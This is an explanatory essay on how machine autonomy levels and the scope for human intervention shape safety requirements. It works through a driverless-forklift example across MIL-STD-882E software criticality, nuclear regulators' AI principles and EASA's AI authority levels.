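# Using levels of machine autonomy and human intervention to decide where safety measures go

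## Machine autonomy, human intervention and safety controls: the basic ideas

Engineers and regulators often sort machines by level of autonomy, which is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task the machine does without a person. Many safety schemes use this level to decide where safety measures go. Measures can be directed at people, through training, alarms, staffing and approval steps, or at the machine, through automatic stops and limits on what it can do. The choice depends on the scope for human intervention, which means a person stopping, correcting or taking over from the machine before harm occurs. If someone can intervene in time, the case for safety can rest partly on that person; otherwise the machine has to be safe without help. Such schemes exist for weapons, reactors, aircraft, ships, cars and, more recently, AI software agents, which are programs that carry out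 multi-step tasks on a computer. In most of these settings people and machines share the work, so engineers analyse them together as one human-machine system.

### One forklift, run in three ways

A driverless forklift is a simple example for explaining the basic terms. It lifts pallets, drives them down warehouse aisles and sets them on racks, and people on foot use some of the same aisles. Forklifts of all kinds are dangerous. The National Safety Council counted 84 US workers who died in 2024 in incidents with forklifts, order pickers or platform trucks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed nine of the 74 forklift deaths in 2017 to vehicles hitting pedestrians. Another 1,850 pedestrians missed days of work because of forklift injuries that year. Their median absence was 20 days, compared with eight for workplace injuries generally.

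A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. In the forklift example, the hazard is a heavy truck moving where someone may walk. Severity is how bad the worst credible outcome is, regardless of its likelihood. For the forklift, that outcome is a death.

Suppose the warehouse can run the truck in three ways. In the approval version, an operator at a screen approves each move before the truck makes it. In the supervised version, an operator in a control room watches several trucks and can halt any of them. In the unattended version, the trucks run overnight with nobody at the controls, though a cleaner may still cross an aisle. The severity of a collision is the same in all three because the truck's weight doesn't change.

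Commercial products are close to the supervised version. Third Wave Automation, a forklift maker, sells software that lets remote operators monitor a fleet of autonomous trucks, according to Automated Warehouse's *Third Wave Automation releases Armada Fleet Management System*. The warehouse owner Prologis tested AI forklifts in a simulated warehouse and judged them effective at picking and placing pallets, but they needed a remote operator for situations they could not handle alone.

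The three arrangements have standard names. The approving operator is in the loop, because each action needs a person's consent. The supervisor is on the loop, watching and able to step in. With the unattended truck, people are out of the loop, because nobody can step in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives similar definitions and adds human-in-command, for people who determine how a system works at a high level.

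These names describe a person's position, but someone can hold the position without doing the work that goes with it. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which observed that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve each strike exercises little judgment, if any. The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines human oversight as requiring at least one person to monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene. A supervisor with ten trucks on ten screens can have a stop button and still not be monitoring truck seven when it needs to be stopped.

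The time available to intervene also matters. Intervention time runs from the first detectable sign of a machine error to the last moment at which harm can be prevented, and it can be short. In an illustrative case, a truck travelling at 2 metres per second brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2a, or 2 metres, to stop. A pedestrian steps out from behind a rack 4 metres ahead and the truck does not react. It covers the first 2 metres in one second, after which braking cannot prevent the collision. Within that second the operator would have to see the person, realise that the truck is not slowing and press the button, and the signal would have to reach the truck.

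If the same truck turns into the wrong aisle, 30 metres from a worker kneeling by a shelf, the operator has 28 metres of travel, or 14 seconds, in which to intervene. A supervisor who is looking at the right screen has a fair chance of doing so in time. Intervention time therefore depends on the particular error and where it happens, and is not a fixed property of the machine.

The version in which an operator must approve the route has a related weakness. The operator can take as long as necessary to check for hazards visible beforehand, such as a worker already in the aisle. But if the pedestrian steps out after the approval, the operator has the same one second to react as the supervisor.

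### Grading what the machine does

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms at depth. They did not think a fully autonomous vehicle was feasible at the time, and they proposed intermediate levels to get some of the benefit. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the condensed version that most later writers reprint and applies it to the forklift.

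| Level | Division of work | Forklift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and does everything | The operator drives by remote control |
| 2 | The computer offers all the options | The screen lists every open route |
| 3 | The computer narrows them to a few | The screen lists three routes |
| 4 | The computer suggests one | The screen recommends a route |
| 5 | The computer acts if the person approves | The truck waits for a click, then drives |
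| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes in a limited time | The truck announces a route and leaves after five seconds |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports | The truck drives, then notifies the operator |
| 8 | The computer acts and reports if asked | The truck keeps a log that the operator can call up |
| 9 | The computer acts and reports if it so decides | The truck sends only the reports it selects |
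| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person | The truck runs with no link to an operator |

The truck that needs approval before it moves is at level 5, and the unattended truck is at or near level 10. The supervised truck is hard to place because its supervisor can stop it halfway down an aisle, and levels 6 to 9 don't cover intervention while the truck is moving. Level 6 lets the operator object before the truck sets off. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, which is too late to prevent the truck from hitting a pedestrian.

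*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) identifies a gap in the original three-page table. At level 6, the 1978 wording has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the list of functions behind the levels contains no stop function. The condensed version changed "plenty of time" to a restricted time. The paper also points out that the original title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took the scale, and the later book adds that the 1978 report was not meant to guide design. A safety scheme that assigns protective measures by level therefore uses the scale for a purpose its inventors did not intend. This use may still be possible, but it needs a separate justification.

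Even so, the levels are still in use. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), a study of software assistants in cars, settles on five, including one where the assistant acts with the user's approval and one where it acts unless the user vetoes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents inside companies, traces the whole tradition of graduated levels to the undersea work.

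Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000 by grading four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. They did this because a single number doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same division, describing an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

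The approval truck shows why the separation helps. Its laser scanners scan the aisle without human help, so it scores high on gathering information. It also scores high on analysis, because its software sorts the returns into racks, pallets and people. It is at level 5 for deciding because the operator must consent. Once the operator consents, the truck steers, brakes and lifts by itself, so it scores high on acting. A different truck might choose its own routes but call an operator whenever it meets a pallet it does not recognise. It would score high on deciding and low on analysis. Weapons vary in the same way. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast precision-guided munitions, which steer themselves toward a target that a person has chosen and trigger themselves, with a Samsung sentry gun that finds targets through motion detectors but does not fire on its own.

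The low score on deciding provides less safety than it appears to. Johnson and colleagues ask who really holds the power when one party gathers the options and the other has no independent way to know what they are. If the operator sees only the truck's map, and the truck's scanners have missed a pedestrian, the operator will approve the route without knowing the pedestrian is there. A human check on the decision catches a sensing error only if the person has another view of the aisle, such as a separate camera.

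The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. *CAI Fluency* (2025) uses a definition from robotics in which automation means carrying out predefined tasks without a person. Autonomy, in a stricter sense, means adapting to situations that nobody explicitly programmed. A truck that follows a magnetic strip and stops when something touches its bumper is automated. A truck that uses a trained vision model to find its way around a spilled load is autonomous in the stricter sense. Yet the first truck may run all night unattended, while the second waits for approval at every turn. People use "autonomy" both for how far a machine works without people and for how far its responses go beyond fixed rules, but these are separate matters. The ten-level scale measures only the first, which is what "level of autonomy" means here.

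The distinction still affects what engineers can prove. They can write down every response of the strip-following truck and test each one. McDermid and colleagues explain that machine-learning developers train a system on examples instead of defining its objectives directly, and that the system then encounters cases that were not among those examples. That is a good reason to keep a truck's emergency braking separate from the software that learned to drive it.

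### Two kinds of control

A human-centred control is a safety measure that works through people. The warehouse could train its staff to stay out of the truck lanes, fit the operator's console with an alarm that sounds when a truck and a person come close, or limit each supervisor to four trucks. A machine-centred control works without a person acting. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the international standard for driverless trucks, gives three examples: overspeed detection, a pressure-sensitive bumper that signals the truck to stop on contact, and a "virtual bumper". The virtual bumper is a sensor that watches one or more zones around the truck and makes it stop, slow down or change path before contact.

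A control is human-centred if it would stop working when every person nearby did nothing, even if its hardware is part of the machine. An emergency stop button is part of the truck, but ISO defines it as a manually actuated device, and it protects nobody until someone presses it. A flashing beacon on the roof is also human-centred because it depends on a pedestrian seeing it.

Machine-centred controls can also be graded. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a safety monitor for robots that work beside people, ranks its possible actions in order of restrictiveness (continue, reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop) and selects the least restrictive one that its safety policy allows. A weakness of machine-centred controls is that they depend heavily on a few parts. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a certification company, notes that some functions of a driverless truck's control system rely on the brakes and especially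 on the system that detects people. If detection fails, the brakes never receive the command, even if they work well. The usual solution is redundancy, such as a second sensor of a different type.

Safety engineers conventionally prefer to remove a hazard first, then to add engineered safeguards, and only then to rely on warnings and training, which need people to do the right thing every time. ISO's truck standard includes all three: rules for preparing the operating zone to eliminate hazards, protective devices, and warning systems with an instruction handbook. For the forklift, removing the hazard could mean a confined zone, an enclosed space that keeps people out. London's Docklands Light Railway, whose trains have long run without human control, shows how far this approach can go. McDermid and colleagues attribute the good record of such systems partly to physical barriers between people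 and the tracks. Because these barriers keep pedestrians away from the trains, the trains don't need to recognise them.

### What the category decides, and what severity decides

This order of preference applies at every level of autonomy. Engineering measures still leave some risk, because a warehouse cannot always fence off its aisles and sensors can miss people. The level of autonomy helps in deciding whether a person can be relied on to deal with the remaining risk.

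The idea to be tested is that the category (in, on or out of the loop) determines which kind of control can work, while severity determines how much of it the hazard needs. Collisions with the unattended truck and the supervised truck are equally deadly, so both need equally strong protection. However, operator training does not protect against a collision with the unattended truck, so the protection has to come from barriers, sensors and brakes. The catalogue text of *Industrial trucks* (2020), from the Slovenian standards body SIST, likewise defines a driverless truck as one whose safety of operation does not depend on an operator.

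Both halves of the idea are in current use. On the "how much" side, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the principle behind IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, that a lower acceptable failure rate calls for a higher integrity level and more effort on safety methods. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E pairs severity with how much control software has over a hazard. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) uses a similar grid for language models, with autonomy on one axis and impact on the other. In the medium band, a person can still validate the output. In the high band, the paper recommends something close to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place.

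*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes an opposing rule, that human involvement should rise with risk. It recommends on-the-loop supervision for low to medium risk, human approval of each output for medium to fairly high risk, and full human command for the highest risk. It applies this rule even to self-driving cars, recommending that a person either confirm safety-critical manoeuvres, such as collision avoidance, or hold strict authority over them.

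Requiring human approval would make things worse when a forklift has one second to avoid a pedestrian. The truck would detect the pedestrian, ask for permission to brake and hit the pedestrian while it waited. Shneiderman (2020), a critic of one-dimensional autonomy scales and a strong advocate of human control, recognises this limit in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. He places airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers in a class where there is no time for a person to intervene, and asks for extremely careful design and extensive testing instead. Human approval works better for decisions that can wait. Sending a truck into an aisle where people are working is a high-risk choice, but the truck can stand still in the meantime, so it is well worth getting a second opinion from a person who can see the aisle.

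## A military standard that sets safety work by how much control software has

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually known as MIL-STD-882E, sets how much analysis and testing software needs. Engineers look this up in a table, based on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. The standard covers weapons, vehicles, equipment and infrastructure from design to disposal. When a defence contract calls for it, suppliers must follow its definitions and general requirements.

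The standard uses degree of control in place of probability only for software. For other hazards, engineers combine severity with the probability of an accident, which the standard calls a "mishap". They can estimate how often a forklift's brake will fail because many similar brakes have been in service. Developers usually write software for one application, so no comparable record exists, and the standard describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine.

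### From a hazard to a list of tasks

The procedure in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the armed services' Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities, starts with engineers listing every function of the system, including undocumented ones that may come with off-the-shelf parts. They then consider four ways each function could fail: it does not happen, works wrongly, happens out of sequence, or happens at the wrong time.

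One of the forklift's functions is to stop for a person. It can kill someone if it stops late or not at all, and the warehouse loses some time if it stops for no reason. Engineers grade the function by its worst consequence, before counting any safeguards, so fitting a better sensor does not change the severity.

The standard has four grades of severity:

- Catastrophic covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.
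- Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
- Marginal covers an injury or illness that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible covers anything smaller.

Stopping for a person is therefore a catastrophic-severity function. Next, engineers assign the software behind it to one of five control categories. The table explains each category in plain words, with a forklift example.

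| Category | What it covers | Forklift example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can detect an error and step in before the accident | One program drives the truck, watches for people and commands the brakes |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software controls such hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to detect the error and step in. The category also covers displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident | The same program, backed by a separate scanner that stops the truck; the supervisor's collision alarm |
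| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | The software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, and several independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. The category also covers information for critical decisions, with the same redundancy | A drive command that takes effect only if a safety controller with two independent sensors confirms a clear path |
| 4. Influential | The software gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it | A weekly report on which aisles are busiest |
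| 5. No safety impact | The software controls nothing dangerous and provides no safety information | A pallet counter |

In the standard, a "control entity" is whatever steps in, which need not be a person. The joint services guide, which defines the term for unmanned systems, allows a human, software logic, or logic built into firmware or a programmable device. The categories therefore don't match whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A truck running overnight in an empty building can be in category 2 or 3 if it has the right independent devices. A truck with a supervisor can be in category 1 if the supervisor has no time to act.

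Severity and control category together give a software criticality index. This is the whole matrix:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has its own level of rigor, which is the set of analysis and test tasks the developer must carry out. If the developer leaves tasks undone, the program must record a risk of a fixed size.

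| Index | Required tasks | Risk recorded if tasks are left undone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have judged the function to have no bearing on safety | None |

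The index measures how much scrutiny the software needs, not its risk, and an index of 1 doesn't make a design unacceptable. The tasks it calls for aren't strictly mandatory either. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the program manager must either fund them or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior authority can accept a High risk. A representative of the people who will use the system must agree before any Serious or High risk is accepted. The joint services guide says that budgets and schedules may influence which tasks a program keeps, and that this will probably leave more risk in the system.

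### The forklift in the matrix

Suppose the unattended truck relies on one program for driving, detecting people and braking. Nothing else can catch that program's errors, so it belongs in category 1. With catastrophic severity, the index is 1, and the developer must analyse the software down to its code.

The warehouse then adds a separate laser scanner, with its own electronics, that applies the brakes when anything enters its zone. If a pedestrian steps out 4 metres ahead, the electronics have one second to react, which is plenty of time. The driving software moves to category 2, but its index stays at 1 because a single independent backup does not reduce the required rigor at catastrophic severity. Categories 1 and 2 differ only in the Critical column, where a backup lowers the index from 1 to 2.

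This caution makes sense because the other safeguards can fail too. The joint services guide recommends checking how much a design depends on its software by drawing a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, and setting the software's failure probability to one. The result is the chance that everything else fails as well. If the scanner misses one person in 1,000, an illustrative figure, then a truck whose driving software always fails will hit one in every 1,000 people who step in front of it. The scanner greatly reduces the risk, but the driving software still needs checking.

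The software needs redundant safeguards to qualify for category 3, and so for index 2. The warehouse could add a radar sensor and a safety controller that releases the brakes only when both sensors detect a clear path. The pressure-sensitive bumper would not count as a safeguard at full speed, because the truck would travel another 2 metres after touching someone. At 0.3 metres per second, the truck would stop within 4.5 centimetres, so the bumper might reasonably count.

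The supervised truck is harder to classify. The supervisor has too little time to save that pedestrian, so without a scanner the function stays in category 1. For the wrong turn, the supervisor has 14 seconds to intervene, so category 2 is plausible. But the alarm that tells the supervisor to act is then safety software too. A failed or late alarm would let the accident happen, so the alarm also falls in category 2 and gets index 1. Adding a supervisor therefore means the developer must also analyse the alarm software down to the code.

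Category 3 requires both an operator who must complete the command and redundant sources of information. The approval truck meets the first requirement, but an operator who sees only the truck's own map has just one source. The operator also approves only the route, not the braking, so the braking software remains in category 1 or 2. Engineers therefore assign a category to each function, and one truck can have functions in all five.

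### When nobody can check the code

Index 1 is a serious obstacle when the software is a trained neural network. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, examined this problem for the US Navy, where all three worked on weapons or system safety.

In code-level analysis, people who understand the software read the parts that carry out a dangerous function and look for particular faults. Under the joint services guide, they check whether the timing is correct, whether the code handles abnormal inputs, whether it contains unused sections or unintended functions, and whether two processes could corrupt the same data.

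Index 1 also adds a demanding form of testing called modified condition/decision coverage, which shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might say that the truck brakes if it is moving and the scanner either detects a person or reports a fault. This rule has three conditions, and four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each one affects whether the truck brakes.

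A trained network has few rules of this sort. Most of its program is arithmetic on numbers set during training, so a tester could run every line and still not know whether the network will recognise a kneeling worker. Nagy and colleagues judged that testing every possible input is theoretically possible for only some designs, and that the calculations would take too long for nearly all systems, even small ones. A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256 to the power of 307,200 possible versions.

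They concluded that a developer probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for such a function. Without new methods of analysis, they argued, the most effective remedy is to make the trained software matter less to safety, either by reducing the severity of the possible accident or by lowering the function's autonomy, which moves it to a higher-numbered category. For software that controls dangerous hardware and could cause a catastrophe, they considered category 3 the best attainable.

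The worked example is a fictional delivery system based on real naval research. Two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way, and each robot then walks to the same recipient with a package. The packages are hazardous, so handing one to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. A trained planning tool sets the route, and the robots follow it by GPS. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function hands navigation to a neural network that recognises the recipient's side profile. The developers have some real images of the recipient, but much of the training data is synthetic, including the background buildings, lighting and rain. Other people on the street may look similar from the side.

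Timing is also a hazard because the recipient will leave after the first delivery, so a late robot might give its package to a stranger. Another trained network adjusts the robots' speed and direction to make them arrive together. The paper calls the recognition function a "seeker", the usual word for the part of a missile that finds its target, and the story reads like a stand-in for a guided weapon.

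Nagy and colleagues found that the ordinary hazard analysis still worked for assigning severity and control category, since neither depends on whether a function uses machine learning. They added questions for what comes next. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. Any function that scores at least one point needs three further entries in the analysis:

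- Engineers name the algorithm. If it is a deep network, they record whether there is enough training data and whether the team considered simpler methods.
- They explain why conventional code could not do the job.
- They justify the function's autonomy by documenting how the design can or cannot include a human in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, as a check.

If no check is possible, engineers must document the function's weaknesses, its expected success rate, where its training data came from and whether outsiders will review that data. Developers later analyze each message or database query that feeds the network. They consider whether corruption would call for extra training examples, and whether they could find or create enough realistic ones.

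A remote operator could compare a robot's camera image with a photograph of the recipient before the handover. The robot can stand still while the operator checks, but only briefly, because the recipient may leave. A conventional check might be a lock on the package that opens only with a code the recipient already has. The lock would keep the package closed even if the network and the operator both misidentified a stranger as the recipient.

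The team had finished analysing the design but was still building the software, so the paper has no evidence that lowering autonomy prevented errors. The argument also has a gap, because index 2 drops the code analysis but still requires in-depth testing and analysis of the architecture and design. The paper's list of stakeholder concerns includes what such analysis would mean for a network that its developer barely understands. Moving the network to index 2 therefore removes one impossible task, but the remaining tasks may be nearly as hard.

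The stronger reason to follow their advice is that the safeguard that justifies the move can be simple enough for engineers to analyse properly, such as a scanner with a few hundred lines of conventional code. Under the standard, an item that protects against a catastrophic hazard is itself safety-critical, so the scrutiny shifts from the network, which could not pass it, to a device that can. This advantage disappears if the safeguard is a person, because the standard has no level-of-rigor table for people. For operators, its appendix lists training, demonstrations, tests and warnings.

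### Revisions and local rules since 2012

The current version is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. The standards catalogue GlobalSpec listed it as active and most current in June 2026 (*MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023). Change 1 was part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians, according to *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a briefing by two Pentagon engineering officials, DeLuca and Vega.

A successor, 882F, has been under discussion for years. The Pentagon chartered a working group in September 2021 to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or adopt one from outside government. DeLuca and Vega reported that by October 2024 a technical team had found 62 gaps in 882E and the group had scheduled six meetings to review them. The Air Force would write 882F only if the group recommended a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approved it, and would then publish the changes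 in increments, with an 882G to follow. In September 2025 the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering still listed the group as working on the update.

Local rules have changed faster. Arnold Engineering Development Complex (2026) set out requirements for its own Air Force test facilities on 1 May 2026 in *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program*. The requirements still build on Change 1 and reprint the same five definitions and matrix, with letters replacing the category numbers. But two of Arnold's additions are directly relevant to the value of lowering autonomy.

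A catastrophic-severity function that moves from category 2 to category 3 has an index of 2, which corresponds to Serious risk. Arnold treats a Serious software risk as High, and High-risk software needs code analysis, so the function still needs the analysis that Nagy and colleagues hoped to avoid.

The other rule limits how much an analysis can count on a person to prevent an accident. Arnold puts the probability of human error in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. If engineers rely on human action as a main safeguard, they may not rate the accident as less likely than level C, which Arnold defines as one failure in 100 to 999 cycles. A catastrophic accident at level C is a High risk in both the parent standard's risk matrix and Arnold's. Arnold also does not let an analysis go forward for review if it leaves a High risk to personnel. An operator's vigilance therefore cannot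 be the main protection against a hazard that could kill someone. These rules apply only at Arnold, but they close a loophole that the parent standard leaves partly open.

### Credit for a nominal human

A contractor could exploit that loophole by adding a person mainly to improve the paperwork. Suppose the contractor finds code analysis of the forklift too expensive and hires one supervisor to watch ten trucks. At catastrophic severity, this doesn't change the index, because categories 1 and 2 have the same one. But if the worst credible outcome were a permanent partial disability, the severity would be Critical, and adding the supervisor could relax the index from 1 to 2. The contractor would then save the cost of code analysis, even if the supervisor never watched the right screen.

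The standard's appendix is more lenient. It gives example criteria for rating a software defect by how many independent safeguards remain to prevent a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is High with none left, Serious with one, Medium with two and Low with three. The criteria count "interlocks or human actions" equally. If a defect in the driving software leaves only the scanner to protect a pedestrian, the risk is Serious. Counting the supervisor as well makes it Medium, whether that person supervises one truck or ten. The appendix is only guidance, but a program seeking a better rating could easily cite it.

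Advice to lower autonomy can add to the temptation. Nagy and colleagues include among their best-practice questions whether a control entity, such as a human operator, could be inserted into the loop to change the category. This question is useful if the operator can catch the error, but harmful if the only purpose is to get the new category.

Defenders of the standard can reply that its definitions already exclude a human who supervises in name only. Category 2 applies only when the design allows time for "predetermined safe detection and intervention". Engineers must therefore establish in advance what will reveal the error, what the response will be and whether there is time for it, rather than rely on a supervisor to notice the problem and improvise. In category 3, the safeguards must be able to respond within any time-critical period. The Department of Defense also requires programs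 to validate that every safeguard they choose is effective, through analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. In the forklift example, the supervisor therefore gets no credit as a safeguard for the pedestrian 4 metres away, and gets some credit for the wrong turn only if the alarm works and the supervisor can be shown to respond within 14 seconds.

This defence is right about what the standard requires, but it depends heavily on the analyst. The standard gives no figures for human response times and prescribes no test of whether a supervisor with ten screens reacts soon enough, which has to be settled by experiment. For displays that call for immediate action, its definition assumes that the time available "does not exceed" the time required for an adequate response. Read literally, this means the operator has no time to spare and perhaps too little. The drafters almost certainly meant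 the reverse, but Arnold's 2026 reprint repeats the sentence unchanged.

### How much checking, and which safeguard

The matrix determines how thoroughly developers must check the software, but not whether they should fit a scanner, hire a supervisor or build a fence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, similarly argues that the military standard does little to define specific mitigation strategies matched to the level of risk.

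The only guidance comes from a separate five-step ranking, the order of precedence, which is a version of the usual preference for removing hazards first and relying on training last. It inserts a step between removing the hazard and adding engineered devices, in which engineers alter the design to make an accident less likely or less severe. It ranks warning devices above signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Programs should avoid relying on those last four measures alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

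This ranking is the same for all five control categories. MIL-STD-882E uses the level of autonomy, together with severity, to decide how much checking the software gets, not whether safety measures go into people or into the machine.

Late in a project, safety work can still shift towards changing what people do. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities observe that by the end of software testing, it is usually too late to influence the design, and the remaining options are procedures and training for operators and maintainers. A forklift developer who discovers at that stage that the truck fails to detect kneeling workers will be tempted to write a rule against kneeling in the aisles. The standard permits such a rule as an extra precaution, but no amount of training or warning allows engineers to record the hazard as eliminated. They may do that only when the hazard is no longer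 present, as when a new layout keeps people out of the trucks' aisles.

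## How nuclear, aviation, shipping, road and European Union rules use levels of autonomy

Civil regulators, like engineers who work under MIL-STD-882E, must decide how far a safety case can count on a person. Most also sort machines by autonomy, but they use the result differently. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer do less engineering work if drivers can avoid the harm. The new code for autonomous ships calls for both a person who can take over and a ship that can cope when that person is out of reach.

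### Nuclear power: four regions on one chart

Nuclear reactors have long had protection systems that shut them down without human action if a measurement such as pressure crosses a fixed limit. Regulators have less experience with software that learned its behaviour from data. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2024) set out shared principles for such software in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The principles are not binding, and each regulator can still make its own decision about a particular use.

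The regulators place each AI system on a chart. The horizontal axis shows the system's autonomy, and the vertical axis shows how much a failure could affect safety or security. Systems in the left half inform or advise a person who makes the decision, while those in the right half make the decision themselves, either under human supervision or with little or no human intervention expected.

| Region | Autonomy | Possible effect of failure | What the regulators look for |
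|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower | Minimal or none | Developers may have more flexibility |
| 2 | Higher | Minimal or none | Operators keep the AI maintained and up to date, since people may have less time to respond to its faults |
| 3 | Lower | Significant | Someone verifies the output robustly before anyone acts on it |
| 4 | Higher | Significant | The AI works properly, or sturdier systems contain its failure |

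An AI tool that helps to design or maintain a safety system falls in region three. Its users can check the output before they act on it, perhaps for weeks. The danger is an error that the check misses. Suppose the tool proposes control logic for a backup cooling pump, and the logic fails only when two valves close in an unusual order. If the reviewers' tests don't cover that order, the error may go unnoticed until someone needs the pump. An approval step is therefore not enough, and safety depends on the people and methods that verify the output. The regulators also warn of common-cause failure, since one mistake in an AI system that several plants share could affect all of them.

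In region four, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. The regulators give the example of control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised. Safety measures here have to be built into the machine. An AI controller might adjust the flow of water to a steam generator, while a conventional circuit shuts the reactor down if the water level crosses a fixed limit. The circuit works whatever the reason for the AI's bad choice, and engineers can test it thoroughly. It does the same job as the forklift's separate laser scanner.

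The three regulators favour the simplest technology that can do a job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. They accept that conventional equipment cannot always intervene effectively, and that some failures could be so serious that an operator would struggle to justify using AI at all. But AI can also reduce risk, for example when a machine working inside a glove box, a sealed cabinet for hazardous material, spares workers a dose of radiation. If the chance that the machine damages the cabinet is negligible compared with that benefit, the risk may be tolerable.

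Placing a system on the chart can be difficult because an engineer who looks only at the equipment it serves can underestimate the consequences. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyses maintenance data from a turbine plant and recommends skipping some of the work. The system has no direct role in safety, but less maintenance could make the turbine shut down unexpectedly more often. Those shutdowns would also shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection system.

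The axis also mixes the two common meanings of "autonomy". A reactor protection system is only automation by the regulators' definition, but it acts without people, which is what the axis tracks. Region four is hard because people have no time to check the AI's output and can't fully analyse its behaviour beforehand. Neither axis has figures, and the chart leaves out the hazards of handing a reactor back to its operators at a bad moment.

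### Aviation: how much authority the machine has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without someone else's approval. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning uses the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished to define three levels, each split in two.

| Level | What the AI does | What the user can do | User's authority |
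|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Makes every decision | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Makes every decision | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Checks every decision and intervenes in any action | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions relatively independently | Monitors actively and intervenes in any action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself | Overrides selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
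| 3B | Decides and acts by itself | Nothing, because no user is involved | None |

A system that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or change is at level 1B. One that decides to continue an automatic landing, while the pilot can still choose to go around, is at level 2A.

The most important boundary for safety is between 2B and 3A. At 2B, a person is actively monitoring and may spot a problem unaided, whereas at 3A the person steps in after an alert, so a machine has to detect the problem first. If the machine raises no alert, the person's power to override is useless. A safety case at level 3A therefore has to cover the alerting system as carefully as the person who responds to it.

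The amount of safety work depends on both the AI level and the assurance level that aviation engineers give each part. For aircraft, assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA said it would at first reject systems trained on labelled examples if any machine-learning part needed level A or B, or the equivalent top levels in air traffic management. For systems trained on unlabelled data, it would accept only level D or its equivalents. These limits apply even when a pilot has full authority.

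Aircraft designers can often give a part a lower assurance level if an independent part backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, but it plans to revisit the restriction once it has more experience.

Applicants give the whole system one fixed AI level, the highest that applies, and choose the higher level if in doubt. They classify the main task that the person and the AI share, and EASA warns them against dividing it into small functions. Otherwise, a minor function that nobody was meant to supervise could give the whole system a high level. MIL-STD-882E instead grades each function separately.

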